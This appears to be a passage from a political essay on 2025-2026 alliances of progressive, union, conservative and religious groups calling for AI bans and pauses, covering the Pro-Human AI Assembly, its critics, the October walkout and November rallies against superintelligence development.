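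The organizer was the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, which had been seeking support on the right for some time. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported in October 2025 that Bannon had signed the institute's statement against superintelligence. In January 2026, about 90 people from the left, the right and religious groups met at a hotel in New Orleans, with no one from the AI industry present, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*. They produced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Writing on the institute's behalf in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) presented the declaration as a definition of the movement's goals.

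Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* counts 34 principles in the declaration (NPR counted 33). They include labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen, Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it. Meredith Whittaker, who had compared extinction warnings to ghost stories in 2023, also signed. The measures on labels, personhood and liability don't depend on a belief in superintelligence, so she may not have changed her mind.

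The speakers in September were as mixed as the signatories. Those from the left and the unions included Sanders, Casar, Liz Shuler, Randi Weingarten and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA. The Republicans included Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Representative Chip Roy. Amy Kremer, whose earlier group had organized the rally in Washington on January 6, 2021, shortly before Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, also spoke. So did actors, clergy, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Curi (2026) had reported in *Scoop* that Coxon would take part.

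The assembly's speakers agreed on little besides the companies. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and knowledge, and to "take all Chinese nationals out of the labs."

### The charge of legitimizing the far right

Joseph Kishore attacked the event the next day in the World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026). He accused Sanders and the union leaders of "politically legitimizing the fascist right" and helping to disorient the growing opposition to Trump. As evidence, he noted that Max Tegmark, the institute's founder and chair, introduced Sanders and Bannon in almost the same words. He also cited Blackburn's promise to deport immigrants.

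Kishore's other complaint is about money. The speakers denounced oligarchs at an event organized by the institute, which had started with $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015. In 2021 the institute received cryptocurrency worth some $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, about 160 times what the Musk Foundation gave it that year. In 2022 it offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by a Swedish outlet that, Kishore writes, spreads antisemitic conspiracy theories, but it later withdrew the offer and says it paid nothing. It also spent $8 million on advertising in five states in early 2026, according to Dawn. The left has long objected to effective altruism's donors, and the objection applies here too, because a few rich men paid for a movement that opposes oligarchy. Musk's money doesn't seem to have bought the institute's loyalty, since the ban it promotes would apply to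 his own company.

The participants defended the alliance in their own terms. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders said regulating AI is neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". Casar thought they were closer than ever to "breaking the dam" on AI protections. Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". The organizers spoke of common humanity and trust.

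There is also an unstated practical reason, which is that a ban would need Republican votes in the Senate. Working with Republicans like Blackburn has already produced one result. In July 2025 she proposed the amendment that removed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, as the AFL-CIO wanted.

Kishore gives no evidence that anyone at the assembly intended to weaken the opposition to Trump. In his speech, Sanders called the president's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing". Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax the day before, so when Bannon contradicts him on this subject, he divides the right at least as much as he confuses the left. Still, sharing a stage with Bannon is a concession, because he got a respectful introduction in front of union leaders and offered nothing in return on immigration or anything else their members care about.

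A better objection to such an alliance is that Congress could easily enact the limits on chip exports that Sanders and Bannon both favor, though for different purposes, and ignore the treaty. The left would then have helped enact half of Bannon's program and made its own harder to achieve, because the Chinese government would have less reason to negotiate once it had lost access to the chips and seen its scientists expelled from American laboratories.

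The institutions that came out of the assembly don't have a single purpose either. People from the Future of Life Institute and Project Liberty, the investor Frank McCourt's organization, co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which began that day with more than 50 organizations. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) lists investment among the coalition members' fields. The coalition wants to coordinate policy, design its own AI systems, and create demand for better ones. This is a plan for a different AI industry, and a socialist might fairly ask who would own it. Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026) reports that, the day after the assembly, Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI.

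### The walkout of October 20

The left also held street protests, mostly without the right. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions founded the campaign group Irreplaceable in August, and the group called a walkout for October 20 to demand a freeze on AI development. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses. UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, which relays a France 24 report, puts the number of cities at more than 50.

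The number of places was more impressive than the one crowd KQED counted, about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Turnout elsewhere is unclear, and so is how many people left work, which is what gives a walkout its force. Irreplaceable compares its campaign to June 12, 1982, when a million people filled Central Park to demand a nuclear freeze. The freeze campaign had been organizing for about two years by then, and Irreplaceable for only about two months, but the gap in turnout is still enormous.

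The list of partners gives some idea of why organizations joined. Of the 18, three seem to work mainly on AI (Humans in Control, Evitable and Stop the AI Race), three are environmental groups (the Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders and Food & Water Watch), and one is the nurses' union. The other eleven are mostly progressive groups with broad or unrelated programs, such as the Women's March, Make the Road States and Schools Drop ICE. None is obviously conservative, so the list does not show the alliance Kishore feared.

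Extinction seems to have given most of these organizations an occasion to join more than a reason. Irreplaceable opens its page with Hubinger and Coxon, but its slogan promises to defend "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives", in that order. KQED describes placards in San Francisco that read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". An environmental group would have had the same reasons to march even if it had never heard of Coxon. Jobs were an obvious theme for a wider public, since 71 percent of Americans expect AI to cause job losses, according to the survey that UA.News cites.

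The motives are hard to separate completely, because a protest against a data center can serve all of them. The antiwar writer in Common Dreams values data centers as "points of democratic leverage" because they need permits, water and a connection to the grid, but opposes stopping them all indiscriminately. A neighbor who objects to the noise will want to stop the nearest data center regardless of what it is used for.

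The campaign led with extinction, and at least some of its supporters came out to talk about water. This counts against the claim that extinction talk diverts opposition. It is also a reason not to assume that everyone who marched believes in existential risk.

### The November rallies and after

Stop the AI Race, a smaller campaign, kept to the single issue. On November 14, it gathered about 150 people outside OpenAI's headquarters, roughly six times the October crowd, according to an AFP report on the Greek news site Enikos. It had announced rallies in about 20 cities, including Paris, Montreal and Berlin. The demonstrators wanted Trump and Xi, who were about to meet in Shenzhen, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. The group's founder, Michaël Trazzi, said he feared that American or Chinese companies would soon build an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone present.

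San Francisco is a poor place to judge which message appeals more, because so many people who worry about superintelligence live nearby. It is also easier to attend a protest on a Saturday than on a Tuesday. Neither protest was large, and a Berkeley student at the November rally admitted that people might hear the movement as a whisper.

Other parts of the left continued their work without using the extinction argument. In *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, Smith (2026) introduces a November interview with JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, two organizers who have written a history of the tech workers' movement. In the introduction, Smith describes workers campaigning against their employers' contracts with the military, the police and immigration enforcement, and does not mention losing control of AI. By early December, though, Weingarten had called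 for a pause and Sanders was quoting Hubinger on the Senate floor.

Phillips hoped that labor and state regulation would put pressure on the companies in a "pincer movement". He also asked the left not to treat whistleblowers as tech bros or construction workers as class traitors. The people in Smith's article could provide much of the labor side. Anthropic could replace Coxon, who resigned alone, but it would be much harder to replace a few hundred researchers who refused together to train a model they thought unsafe. The tech workers' movement already has practice in refusing.
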